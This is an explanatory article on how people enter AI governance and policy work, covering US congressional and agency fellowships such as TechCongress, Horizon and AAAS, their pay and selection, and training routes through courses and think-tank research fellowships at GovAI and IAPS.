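# Building a talent pipeline for AI governance and policy work

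## Policy jobs, fellowships and how people reach them

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the work of designing them. Some of that work happens in legislatures and government agencies, and much of it happens in think tanks, research organisations that produce policy analysis and proposals, usually from outside government. The field's "talent pipeline" is the loose collection of courses, fellowships, grants and hiring practices through which people get these jobs, and its best-known programmes operate in Washington.

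Many people enter AI policy work through fellowships, which are paid, fixed-term training posts, often in a congressional office, an agency or a think tank. Staff at the host office direct the fellow's work, but a nonprofit or philanthropic foundation often pays the salary.

### What the jobs consist of

Every member of the US Congress has a personal office, whose staff usually cover several issues each. *Capitol Hill staff 101*, written by the physicians' association AAFP for its advocates, explains that these staff are hired by the member and answer only to that member. Members also set their own employment policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025), so a job-seeker faces hundreds of small employers rather than one large one.

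Joel Burke, who worked in both chambers, divides the job in *Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow* into research and policymaking, meetings with constituents and other interested parties, and support for the member. Anna Nickelson's *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow* gives a better idea of the proportions. Nickelson, a roboticist, spent a year from January 2025 with Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, on the team that handled his Commerce Committee work. Committee business took up most of her time. Before each hearing or markup (a session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it), the team spent two to five days on a briefing memo. They researched the topic and the witnesses, met constituents and interest groups, looked up the senator's own history on the subject, and condensed their findings into a few pages. Then they wrote questions that he could ask,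 and a witness could answer, within the five minutes each senator gets.

She also drafted bills with offices of both parties, wrote oversight letters and explained to colleagues why companies spend millions protecting the numbers that make up a neural network. News events regularly disrupted her plans. After a flood in New Mexico, for example, she rewrote hearing questions while brushing her teeth. She left longer projects for recess. Her subjects included broadband, privacy, telecoms and data centres as well as AI, and anyone who joins a personal office to work on AI should expect to spend many days on something else.

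Committee staff work for a congressional committee and specialise in its field. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, hires most of them, and the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, hires the rest. *Congressional Staff* (Pontius and Bullock, 2003) lists their duties as hearings, markups and reports, plus help on the floor and in the conference committees where the House and Senate reconcile their versions of a bill. Allison Jia, a Stanford computer science graduate, spent the summer of 2024 working for the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on a bill about how federal agencies buy and use AI. She recounts in *Tech Ethics & Policy* (2024), published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, that her team took comments from more than 100 companies, civil society groups and agencies and revised the text as it went. When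 she disagreed with a definition in the bill, she researched the point and argued it, and her colleagues changed the wording.

That closeness to the text is why 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser that grew out of effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good), ranks legislative jobs on committee and leadership staff above those in personal offices. Its *Congressional staffer* suggests starting in a personal office, often with administrative work, as one way to reach those jobs. *Congressional Staff* (Petersen, 2010) describes short career ladders on which people gain substantial responsibility in relatively little time.

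Agencies carry out the laws that Congress passes, write detailed rules and buy technology for their own use. Julia Lin, another of the Stanford fellows, spent her summer at the Department of Health and Human Services. She helped a team improve the delivery of benefits to people in a financial crisis, worked on a proposal for an AI "learning lab" for federal agencies, and interviewed federal, state and local officials about their use of AI. Agency staff also influence legislation. Congressional offices told the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, that they often consult agency staff as technical experts before drafting a bill. Agencies fill most of their posts through civil-service procedures, and each administration adds its own political appointees. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* warns that most federal roles require US citizenship. Many policy jobs are also partisan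 enough that past donations to one party can count against an applicant.

Think tanks hire their own staff directly, and many accept non-citizens. Their staff write reports, brief officials and hold events. They aim to influence policy, and most have an ideological orientation. *Think Tanks (Research Institutes & Policy Institutes)*, from MIT's careers office (CAPD), distinguishes them from universities on both counts. In a fairly typical junior post, Jon Ball spent a summer at the American Enterprise Institute reporting on meetings, helping finish conference proceedings, giving technical support to researchers analysing news coverage, and teaching colleagues about AI.

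The programmes that placed Nickelson, Burke and the Stanford students published these accounts, which are good evidence of what fellows do all day but much weaker evidence of how much difference their work made.

### Why outside programmes arose

Congressional staff were complaining about a lack of expertise well before the current AI boom. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) cites a 2016 survey in which 81% of senior staffers called access to high-quality, nonpartisan policy expertise very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with what they had. That question covered all areas of policy. For AI in particular, supporters of the new programmes usually cite the figure that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government.

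Stanford HAI used this figure in October 2024 to explain why its fellowship exists. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, repeats it without a source in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The figure comes from the Taulbee Survey, the Computing Research Association's long-running survey of computing departments in North America, by way of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* gave 0.67% for 2021 graduates, and *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* gave 0.76% for 2022 graduates.

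These percentages represent a handful of people. Subtracting the graduates who went to industry and academia from the totals in the charts leaves two people in government for 2021 and three for 2022. The claim is also out of date. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 2021 was the low point, and 1.96% of the 2024 graduates entered government, or nine people by the same subtraction. About five from the class of 2020 had done so. With counts this small, two or three people's decisions can double or halve the share.

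Two per cent is still very little, and the subtraction never reaches ten in any year from 2010 to 2024. But the figure is a poor measure of how much AI expertise governments have:

- Only 182 of the 297 departments surveyed sent in answers for the 2024 edition.
- The survey records where people go straight after the doctorate. It misses the engineer who joins an agency at 35, and everyone who stopped at a master's degree.
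- Many of these graduates could not take most federal jobs if they wanted to. People who were not US residents earned 55% of the doctorates in AI software fields that American universities awarded in 2024.

What the number does show is that the US government recruits almost nobody directly from AI doctoral programmes.

Low pay and slow procedures are the usual explanations for why governments struggle to hire AI talent. Founders Pledge describes public hiring as slow, hard to navigate and much worse paid than the private sector. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) says that companies training the most advanced models spend roughly 29 to 49% of their total costs on labour, and that AI salaries are higher than those for other computing jobs. Yet thousands of AI professionals applied when the Biden administration began a recruitment drive under its executive order of October 2023, according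 to the White House's *AI Talent Surge Progress Report* (2024). The number of applications doesn't show how many people were hired, but it suggests that pay does not deter everyone and that a shortage of willing people was not the whole problem.

Keeping specialists has since become a problem too. More than 10,000 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left federal jobs in 2025, about 14% of all such staff at the end of 2024, according to The Daily Beast's *US Government Hit by Exodus of STEM PhDs Under Trump*. At 14 research-heavy agencies, departures outnumbered new hires by eleven to one. Few of those who left can have been AI specialists, because so few had joined. But the total loss is far larger than the intake of a fellowship that places one or two dozen people a year.

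### How the programmes began

Travis Moore, who had worked for a House Democrat for six years, explored the idea of a fellowship for technologists in 2013 and 2014. His model was the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's programme, which brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year. The resulting nonprofit, TechCongress, was in its eleventh year in early 2026, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes*, so it began in 2015 or 2016. By early 2026 it had placed 140 people. In 2018 Allan Dafoe published a research agenda for AI governance at Oxford, where the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) developed around it. Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on technology and national security, in 2019. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and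 Cari Tuna. It advertised its Technology Policy Fellowship in 2021, and the first 15 fellows started work in the summer of 2022. The Horizon Institute for Public Service also began in 2022. It is a nonprofit that trains AI and biosecurity specialists and places them in federal offices and think tanks.

Open Philanthropy stated in its launch notice, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, that the fellowship aimed to grow the community of people working where US policy overlaps with the funder's longtermist priorities. (Longtermism is the view that the welfare of people in the far future deserves great moral weight.) Critics of private funding later emphasized such links between a funder's priorities and policy work. The fellowship offered training, mentorship and a full-time, fully funded post for 6 or 12 months, with a possible second term. Open Philanthropy (2022)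 recommended $2,869,940 for the 2022 cohort of 15 fellows, or about $191,000 each if all of it went on the fellows.

Open Philanthropy's published list of the first class of its *Technology Policy Fellowship* shows that ten of the 15 fellows went to think tanks, three to executive agencies and two to Congress. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Only three of the AI fellows had government placements: Lisa Einstein at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich, and Julia Pan with a Senate Commerce subcommittee. The other seven went to Brookings, Carnegie, CSET and similar institutions. The AI fellows were not all technical; they included a physicist who had worked at Nvidia and several computer scientists, but also a researcher in war studies. Open Philanthropy has since closed the programme, and its archived page now directs applicants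 to the funder's grants for career changes.

### The usual stages of entry

What exists today looks roughly like a ladder with four rungs: a course, a short research fellowship, a placement and a permanent job.

Courses require the least commitment. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won’t matter* (2026) recommends the AI governance course from BlueDot Impact, a training nonprofit, for learning the field. GovAI runs a free 12-week programme for people who already work in government or think tanks, with three hours of reading and two hours of evening sessions a week. Horizon's Career Accelerator runs online from September to May. Besides teaching, it gives participants a mentor, help with applications, introductions to hiring managers and up to $100,000 each in career funding, according to the La Follette School's notice to students in Wisconsin, *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career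 Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

A seasonal fellowship is a research post of about three months. GovAI runs these fellowships in London and Washington. Research fellows there carry out a project of their choice under expert guidance, attend seminars and get to know people in the field. A Washington cohort has about 20 members. GovAI also has a one-year post for research scholars, some of whom have gone on secondment (a temporary posting) to a government.

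Fellows then work in a host office, for a year through TechCongress or ten weeks through Stanford's summer programme. Some go on to permanent government jobs. Victoria Houed applied to TechCongress in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection. She worked in the office of the Speaker of the House instead, then moved to the Commerce Department to work on AI policy.

The four rungs describe what the programmes offer, but many people skip some or take them in a different order. The Horizon Fellowship accepts entry-level, mid-career and senior candidates and requires no policy experience, according to a listing at Rutgers, so an engineer can go directly to a placement. Other people never join an AI programme. *Congressional internships*, a guide for effective altruists, describes internships as one of the most common ways into a congressional job. The 2022 class came by several routes. Di Cooke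 had already held a GovAI fellowship when she joined a think tank. Max Katz came from Nvidia. Joseph Keller had held an earlier science fellowship at the National Science Foundation and then run government relations for the American Psychological Association. Lars Erik Schonander, a TechCongress fellow, was briefing congressional staff for a nonprofit when he decided that it felt odd to advise them without having worked on the Hill.

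### Five views, and where they part

People who agree that governments need to understand AI better still disagree about whom to recruit and who should pay. Some want to put machine-learning researchers and engineers directly into Congress and the agencies. Others would train newcomers through courses and think-tank research and wait for them to rise. A third group prefers experienced professionals from national security, law and policy, because they think these people can learn enough about AI faster than an engineer can learn how government works. Another option is to teach the legislators, aides and regulators who already hold the jobs instead of recruiting new people. Some critics reject the premise, shared by the fellowships, that private donors should pay for people who work on public policy.

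The most basic dispute is whether fellowships change careers and policy in ways that would not have happened without them. Similar programmes in arms control and biosecurity have run for longer, so their record offers some evidence. Officials can take decades to reach influential positions, and AI may develop too quickly for that. Programmes must also decide whether to select people for their concern about catastrophic risk or for tested expertise, and consider whether their recruits can work with both US parties. Programmes in London and Brussels must also adapt to British and EU institutions, which hire, fund and promote officials differently from the US government.

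## The case for placing technical experts in Congress and agencies

Travis Moore started TechCongress because, as a House aide, he kept facing technology questions he could not answer and had few experts to ask. He told Roll Call that Congress is the first branch of government and needs that expertise in-house. Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, extends the argument to federal agencies. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said that the public cannot rely on companies alone to govern important technologies. He argued that government has to do much of this work but struggles because it lacks access to talent and independent expertise.

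Universities, companies and advocacy groups already send Congress plenty of technical advice. Supporters of placements think that much of it arrives too late and that offices can't use much of the rest. Senator Luján's team, for example, had only days to write each hearing memo, so even an excellent paper was no help if it arrived a week later. An outsider may also not know what the member wants, which committee controls the bill or what the other party would accept. A technologist on the staff sees the draft while colleagues can still change it, and can turn a technical objection into legislative text.

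Some outside advisers also have something to sell. David Shorr (2018), in *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, interviewed ten of the programme's fellows and seven of their supervisors for an evaluation that TechCongress wanted. Some described committee offices with an almost continuous stream of visitors. Fellows and supervisors alike said that fellows were especially useful in these meetings, because they could tell when a company's account of its own technology was wrong. Shorr was still interviewing when Mark Zuckerberg testified about the misuse of Facebook data in the 2016 election. One fellow, who had prepared a member for the hearings, blamed the weak questioning on Congress's lack of in-house technical staff. (The same fellow considered their own office an exception, so this was hardly a neutral judgement.)

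Zwetsloot, who recruited staff for CSET, the Georgetown think tank, in 2019, found that technical people without policy experience were risky to hire. It was often easier to hire someone from the policy world and teach them the basics of AI. A fellowship moves the risk of hiring a technologist from the employer to the nonprofit that runs the program. The nonprofit trains the fellow and pays their salary while the office assesses their work. TechCongress hopes that offices will then create their own permanent posts, and Shorr reports that it considers a placement most clearly successful when the office keeps the fellow.

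### From application to placement

Applicants to TechCongress submit a résumé with their name removed, an essay on their qualifications, another on their motivation, and a technology policy memo. TechCongress doesn't forbid using AI but reminds applicants that everyone else has the same language models. According to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, the first round of review is anonymous. Reviewers then hold a 20-minute interview and a 45-minute interview, and check references before making offers. The process takes eight to ten weeks. Reviewers look for technical ability and the ability to explain technology to people unfamiliar with it.

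Fellows move to Washington before they have a congressional office to work in. The 16 who arrived in January 2026 spent three weeks in orientation (TechCongress, 2026). They mapped the organisations that deal with Congress, learned which committees control which subjects, and practised writing memos and planning hearings. Former fellows presented their own work on algorithmic accountability and data privacy. On 29 January, the new fellows met staff from interested offices at a reception on Capitol Hill.

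They then had to find their own placements. TechCongress arranges interviews with offices that have asked for a fellow and uses its contacts to reach others, but the fellow decides where to go. The official timetable allows three weeks for this, although the 2026 interviews ran through February and March. TechCongress says that every fellow has found a placement. That is an impressive record, but someone else pays the fellows' stipends, so we can't infer from it how many offices would spend their own money on a full-time adviser.

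Fellows don't need a security clearance (government permission to see classified information, granted after a background investigation), but committees that require clearances may hesitate to host someone without one. This matters for AI policy because some of it concerns intelligence and military systems.

Horizon trains its fellows before placing them. Selection involves written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Successful applicants then take about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, which they can fit around a job. They study how the federal government works and how to write for policymakers, and finish with a weekend in Washington. Matching follows in April and May, and most placements start in the summer, according to the 2027 timetable in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, which reprints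 Horizon's call for applicants. Horizon helps with introductions and interview preparation, and claims that nearly all its fellows find a match.

A TechCongress fellow reports to a senior staffer, such as a legislative director. Horizon leaves supervision entirely to the host, and Zwetsloot says the organization doesn't give fellows policy positions to promote.

Halfway through the year, TechCongress gathers each class to discuss finding work after the fellowship, and it later offers sessions with a career coach. Senior fellows can draw their stipend for an extra month, and early-career fellows for an extra two weeks. Horizon fellows can seek a second term, which Zwetsloot said in 2023 they could use to move from a think tank into government or the reverse.

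### What fellows may and may not do

Fellows in Congress do much the same work as permanent staff and must follow the same House or Senate ethics rules, which restrict gifts, solicitation, and payment for speeches and articles. TechCongress requires its fellows to sign a statement that they have no conflicts of interest, including any arising from the significant financial interests of a partner or dependant. The government may also require a financial disclosure.

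The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society that runs a much older fellowship, sets out stricter conditions in AAAS's *Step 7*, part of its 2023 application form:

- Fellows choose their own placements and may give no special consideration to any outside sponsor, including AAAS itself.
- Anyone who comes straight from a private company must resign. A leave of absence is not enough.
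- Those who sit on the board of an organisation that lobbies Congress or agencies may have to step down for the year.
- The host office must approve presentations, and fellows need permission to publish anything about their fellowship work.

Another limit is that legislative staff do not coordinate with the member's campaign, which would be illegal, according to a former congressional fellow writing in IEEE-USA InSight. Policy work still has a political side, and offices disagree about how much of it to give fellows. One supervisor Shorr interviewed kept fellows away from politically charged subjects altogether. Another thought that fellows had better political instincts than people gave them credit for and should not be excluded.

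These rules mostly govern fellows' conduct after selection. They do much less to limit a donor's influence over who becomes a fellow, which is what critics of private funding worry about.

### How the three main programmes differ

TechCongress places people only in Congress, while Horizon also places them in executive agencies and think tanks. The AAAS Science and Technology Policy Fellowships (STPF), by far the largest of the three programs, place scientists and engineers in all three branches of government. The 2025–26 class, the 53rd, had 148 fellows, 38 of them in Congress, according to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2025).

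The table gives pay for the 2027 classes of TechCongress and Horizon. The TechCongress pay comes from a TechCongress advertisement (2026). The AAAS range comes from *Science & Technology Policy Fellowship Grant*, Grantable's listing for applicants, and the eligibility rule comes from the University of Chicago.

| | TechCongress | Horizon Fellowship | AAAS fellowships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 months for early-career fellows, 12 for senior fellows | 6 months for junior fellows, 12 for the rest; second term possible | One year |
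| Annual pay | $78,000 early-career; $100,600 senior | $78,000 junior; $130,000 fellow; $190,000 or more senior | $99,000 to $129,000 |
| Latest class | 15 placed in 2026 | 35 planned for 2026 | 148 in 2025–26 |
| Who can apply | US citizens, and some immigrants who arrived as children, with technical knowledge and at least two years' work or a recent graduate degree | People with expertise in AI, biotechnology or another emerging technology | US citizens with a science doctorate or an engineering master's |
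| Who pays | TechCongress, a nonprofit | Horizon, a nonprofit with philanthropic donors | AAAS, the Moore Foundation, scientific societies and others |

Fellows on terms shorter than a year receive less than the annual rates. A TechCongress fellow at the early-career rate receives $65,000 for ten months, and a Horizon junior fellow receives $39,000 for six months, before benefits. Horizon junior fellows can only go to think tanks, so the program is not a direct way into government for people with little experience.

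The pay gap is widest for people with mid-level experience. An engineer with five years' experience would earn at a rate of $78,000 a year through TechCongress and $130,000 through Horizon, possibly for similar work in nearby offices. Horizon's standard salary has risen 24% from $105,000 in 2023. Zwetsloot argued then for holding pay down, because a fellowship that paid too much would attract people who wouldn't take a government salary afterwards. The new senior rate is hard to reconcile with that argument, though a company executive might still take a large pay cut to accept it.

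Citizenship also limits who can take these roles. Horizon opened its 2025 fellowship to permanent residents and to foreign students with temporary permission to work after their studies (*Applications are now open for the 2025 Horizon Fellowship cohort*), while TechCongress and AAAS are much more restrictive. But most federal jobs require citizenship, as 80,000 Hours warns, so a non-citizen who gets a Horizon fellowship may have few government posts to move into afterward.

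AAAS selects fellows from every science on their academic credentials, so most of them need not know anything about AI. It has a separate AI group for congressional offices and committees, formerly called the Rapid Response Cohort in AI. For 2026–27, applicants could apply directly to that group, now called the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI, according to Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025). AAAS also introduced a fellowship in nonprofits, think tanks and companies that year. Some scientific societies choose and pay their own congressional fellows. The American Physical Society, for instance, offered $88,992 for 2026–27, according to the University of Illinois' *Now Open*.

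Such posts can come from government as well as philanthropy. The General Services Administration, a federal agency, runs the Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, which in 2026 sent 17 technologists to ten agencies for a year, according to Nextgov's *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* (2026). Those fellows develop technology projects for the agencies, whereas TechCongress tells applicants that they will advise on policy and won't deliver products.

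### The 2026 classes and the next intake

TechCongress aimed to recruit up to 20 fellows for 2026. Sixteen attended orientation, and TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists 15 placements, ten in personal offices and five on committees, with no explanation of what happened to the sixteenth person. Nine of the 15 have AI in their published portfolios, so not every fellow can be counted as working on AI policy. Among the nine, Hope Mango works on AI, semiconductors, quantum technology and robotics for the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and Jeremy Yu covers AI and energy for Representative Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican. The other six include a fellow on export controls, two who work mainly on privacy, and La Chiara Landrum, who is helping the House Appropriations Committee modernise its procedures.

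Horizon's numbers need similar care. In a January 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported that more than 80 fellows had taken full-time placements since 2022. Another 35, its largest class so far, were to train and start work during 2026. Horizon also credits the fellowship with more than 100 experts in policy roles in the same advertisement, which is consistent with the first figure only if it includes some of the incoming class. Its figure of more than 150 career transitions covers all its programmes, including advice and job-matching for people who never held a fellowship.

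TechCongress and Horizon have both closed applications for their 2027 classes. TechCongress's next fellows start in January, and it will open applications for 2028 in the summer. For 2027 it wanted one or two people with backgrounds in energy and climate, government innovation or research policy, so its definition of a technologist is widening. Horizon's deadline was 30 August 2026, and it plans to make most offers by the end of November. It has added a senior level for people with about 12 or more years of experience, and runs a faster scheme for those who already know government.

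### Two fellows at work

Before her fellowship, Victoria Houed was a software engineer and product manager, not an AI researcher. She had studied industrial engineering at Purdue and built logistics software for the shipping company behind the party game Cards Against Humanity. She had also helped with a friend's mayoral campaign in Chicago. She began her fellowship in January 2020, two months before the pandemic started, in the office of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House.

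Unlike an ordinary member's staff, the staff of an office like that help other offices get what they need and have a hand in almost everything that reaches a vote. In *Bringing Tech to Congress*, a TechPoint interview from during her fellowship, Houed listed self-driving vehicles, broadband, data privacy, election security, disinformation and AI among her subjects, along with the phone apps that warned people of exposure to the virus. She worked on a bill to extend broadband to places with poor service and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. No engineer is an expert in all of these subjects, and she was useful because she could learn a technical subject quickly and explain it to colleagues who had even less time.

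TechCongress lists Lars Erik Schonander in its January 2024 class. He worked for Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, on the Senate Small Business Committee. His degree was in international affairs and economics, but he had been a "policy technologist" at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and could analyse data. Most of his work concerned one programme, Small Business Innovation Research, through which federal agencies give small firms billions of dollars to develop and commercialise technology.

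Schonander describes his work as having three parts. He researched and drafted legislation, which meant reading Congressional Research Service reports, questioning outside experts, and revising the text repeatedly. He occasionally met constituents and business groups, though less often than he would have in a personal office. He also did data science. Staff can ask the Research Service for data analysis, but he found that it doesn't specialise in it, so he analysed the programme's records himself and sorted federal procurement data for a colleague.

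He was proudest of his research into companies that had received money from the programme. He used public sources to look for firms with risky foreign connections. At a hearing in March, Ernst criticised a company whose chief executive sat on the boards of several investment vehicles associated with a state-owned Chinese bank. In May she publicised a report on the subject that he had helped write.

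The Senate later unanimously passed changes to the programme, including tougher checks on firms that receive awards, according to the Office of Senator Joni Ernst's *Senate Passes Ernst Updates to Put Small Businesses First*. It's reasonable to think Schonander's research helped, but nobody can separate his contribution from the effects of Ernst making the issue a priority, becoming the committee's chair and negotiating with both parties. The case does show how a fellow's skill becomes useful to Congress. Schonander could find and analyse evidence that the office wanted and had no one else to produce, and a senator was ready to act on it.

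### The limits of one fellow in one office

Houed told Roll Call that a member's influence depends more on leadership positions, committee assignments and length of service than on good ideas. She had assumed that the members who were loudest on social media held the power. A fellow's influence depends in turn on the host member's, so one who works for a junior member outside the relevant committee may understand a bill better than anyone else in Congress and still have little chance to change it.

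The ten fellows Shorr interviewed spent much more time on oversight and meetings than on bills. Seven had worked on letters to agencies or companies, six had staffed hearings, and five had used meetings in the office. Only two had worked on bills, and one on amendments. Letters can be effective, and one fellow said they shame the recipients into acting. But another thought an office that really cared about something should legislate. TechCongress tells applicants that passing a bill during a fellowship is rare, and prefers to judge success by what fellows learn.

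These interviews are old and few, and Shorr says he wasn't judging performance or looking for weaknesses, as an ordinary evaluation would. He put his criticisms of how TechCongress operates in a separate confidential report. The published version still includes some useful unflattering details. One fellow admitted that he had probably made more work for colleagues at first, because fixing his drafts took longer than writing them from scratch. Another described an office where people competed aggressively for credit. A supervisor complained that fellows often lacked a political filter and could see that a policy would be an improvement, but not whether anyone back home would notice or care.

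Technical knowledge also covers less of the job than the job description suggests. One fellow worried about becoming overconfident in fields he didn't know after he disagreed with two other fellows about an issue in his own speciality. Another, an engineer with more policy experience, attributed their success to being an activist. This complicates the case for technical experts, since it implies that the scarce skill may be knowing how to get something done in Congress. Shorr's answer was to include one or two people with policy experience in each class to guide the rest.

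The short length of fellowships also limits what an office gains from them. Supervisors and fellows told Shorr that newcomers could take on serious work within a month or two, but some said fellows became fully effective only after a year. An early-career TechCongress fellowship lasts ten months. Orientation and the search for an office take at least six weeks of that, and the 2026 search could last until the end of March. After another month or two of learning the job, a fellow has perhaps six months of fully productive work left. A bill can easily take longer than that, and a fellow who leaves in October takes much of what they know with them.

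TechCongress's ten fellows in personal offices reach about 2% of the 535 members of Congress. Zwetsloot acknowledged in 2023 that fellowships are too small to meet the need, and said government needs permanent capacity of its own. So the argument for in-house experts holds only if offices start paying for technologists themselves. TechCongress (2025) counted 30 former fellows, out of 123, who had become full-time congressional staff, which shows that some offices will. But free fellows may discourage other offices from hiring, because an office that can ask for a new one every January has less reason to spend its own budget on a permanent specialist.

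## The case for training newcomers through courses and think-tank research

An expert who joins a congressional office can explain a bill, but someone still has to work out what a good bill would contain. Many AI questions have no settled answer, including how one country could check that another is keeping to an agreed limit on computing power, and when a company's test results mean that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. People who favour training newcomers think the field is too young to have many experts on such questions, and that the best way to get more is to have able people work on them under supervision.

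Ben Garfinkel, who directs GovAI, makes this case in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). When GovAI began ten years earlier, he writes, the most impressive AI systems were little more than toys that could play Go and some Atari games. Officials now have to make decisions about the technology without knowing basic facts about what it can do or fully understanding their options, and with few expert staff to help. GovAI therefore publishes research and trains people to do it. The work requires an unusual mix of knowledge. Someone who studies export controls on AI chips, for instance, has to understand semiconductors, trade law and Chinese industry, and few degrees or jobs teach all three.

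Supervised research also lets employers see who is good at research. Anyone who has read a person's drafts for three months knows far more about them than they could learn from a CV and an interview. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, ran its first fellowship in 2024 with twelve fellows. Three of them did their projects with The Future Society, another AI policy nonprofit, and all three then took jobs there, according to IAPS.

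### What a governance course teaches

BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* is a free online course of about 40 hours. It has six units, each with four to five hours of reading and exercises and a two-hour live discussion. Someone who works in AI governance leads the discussion, and BlueDot Impact says each group has about eight people. Students can take the course over six days or six weeks.

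The course covers how governments and other institutions can shape the development and use of the most capable AI models. It doesn't cover corporate compliance or a company's internal rules on using AI. Most of its examples come from the United States, with others from Britain, the EU, China and international negotiations. Students look at why a policy that works in one political system might fail in another. They also have to write, and defend and revise their views in front of the group.

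BlueDot wants engineers and founders who are curious about policy, professionals from fields such as law, diplomacy and journalism, and people still deciding what to do next. Applicants don't need a technical qualification, though some familiarity with AI helps. Students finish with a plan for their next step, and some can apply to BlueDot for a grant for a project or a career change.

An earlier version of BlueDot's course, the *AI Governance Course* from AI Safety Fundamentals, took about 60 hours, with eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by a four-week project. Experts at Cambridge and GovAI helped design it. BlueDot later offered a 25-hour version before settling on the current 40-hour one.

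In forty hours, or one working week, participants in BlueDot's course can learn the vocabulary and the main arguments, and perhaps discover that they dislike policy work before giving up a job for it. The course is too short to make anyone an analyst, and BlueDot presents it as preparation for fellowships rather than a substitute. BlueDot lists RAND, the European Commission and the Horizon Institute among its alumni's employers. But since it recruits people who already work in policy and technology, the list can't show how many of them the course helped into those jobs.

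### Three months at GovAI

GovAI ran three seasonal fellowships in 2025, two in London and, for the first time, one in Washington. Garfinkel's introduction to the annual report gives the total as 74 participants, while the chapter on training gives 81. If the higher figure is right, GovAI more than doubled its intake in a year.

Applicants for the Washington fellowship submit a written application, take a test of abstract reasoning, and go through interviews and reference checks. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* set no degree requirement and invited both undergraduates and professionals from neighbouring fields to apply. Applicants needed the right to work in the United States.

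GovAI pairs each fellow with a supervisor from its staff or its wider network. Fellows spend the first two weeks exploring possible subjects, then agree on a proposal with the supervisor, which leaves about ten weeks for research and writing. The fellowship manager helps them decide what to produce, which could be a long report, a journal article, an op-ed or a blog post, depending on who needs to read it. Fellows meet their supervisors weekly and show each other unfinished work for criticism.

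The 2026 stipend in Washington was $21,000 and covered only three months. That is equivalent to $84,000 a year, slightly more than the early-career rate at TechCongress.

Choosing a research question is a large part of the training, because the question has to be small enough to answer in the time available and useful to someone making a decision. Amelia Michael's work at GovAI is a good example, although her position as a research scholar lasted a year. American companies were increasingly interested in building data centres in the United Arab Emirates, but it wasn't clear whether building there was cheaper than in the United States. Michael estimated the cost of building and running a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in each country. The totals were about the same. Energy was cheaper in the United States, but construction cost more and permits took longer. She concluded that something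 other than cost probably explained the companies' interest, such as subsidies, new business in the region, or a wish to insure against delays at home.

Her estimates were provisional because nobody had yet built a data centre of that size in the Emirates, public data were sparse, and the model left out differences in how long large sites wait for a grid connection. Many congressional aides could use estimates like these, but few would have time to produce them.

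Other projects draw on what a fellow already knows. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat who had spent two years learning Cantonese and written Chinese, used a winter fellowship at GovAI to study how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on advanced AI. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents 16 fellows from the latest Washington cohort, some of whom extended their earlier work while others chose subjects entirely new to them.

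In 2026 GovAI added an applied track in London for people who want to work in AI governance but not mainly as researchers. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* gives examples of earlier applied projects: organising an event, managing a project to engage policymakers, planning communications for a new organisation, and writing memos on a policy then under discussion. Fellows in 2026 received a £12,000 stipend and chose their own projects with a mentor's advice. For 2027, GovAI and its partners will propose the projects, as the UK's AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving have done before, so the track will look more like a short placement with a client who wants the work done.

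### How IAPS and RAND differ

IAPS usually places fellows in work that a mentor has already started. Its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* accepts only a few independent proposals in each cohort, and mentors make the final decision on whether to take a fellow. Newcomers therefore get a problem that somebody already cares about and a supervisor with a reason to read their drafts. But they get less practice in working out which problems matter, which may be the harder skill to learn.

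The fellowship begins with two weeks in Washington, where fellows receive training, plan their projects and meet people in the field. They spend the remaining ten weeks in Washington, in London or at home. Research fellows write something for publication, while applied fellows might run a workshop or work on policy memos. The standard stipend is $18,000, up from the $15,000 that Rutgers advertised for summer 2026. Fellows who stay in Washington get another $3,000, for a total of $21,000, the same as GovAI's 2026 fellows.

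IAPS's fellowship has grown from twelve fellows in 2024 to 28 in 2026, and IAPS expects to take up to 45 in spring 2027. These newcomers to AI policy often already have work experience. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a second-year undergraduate alongside a former senior official at the US Army, and ten of the 28 are senior fellows.

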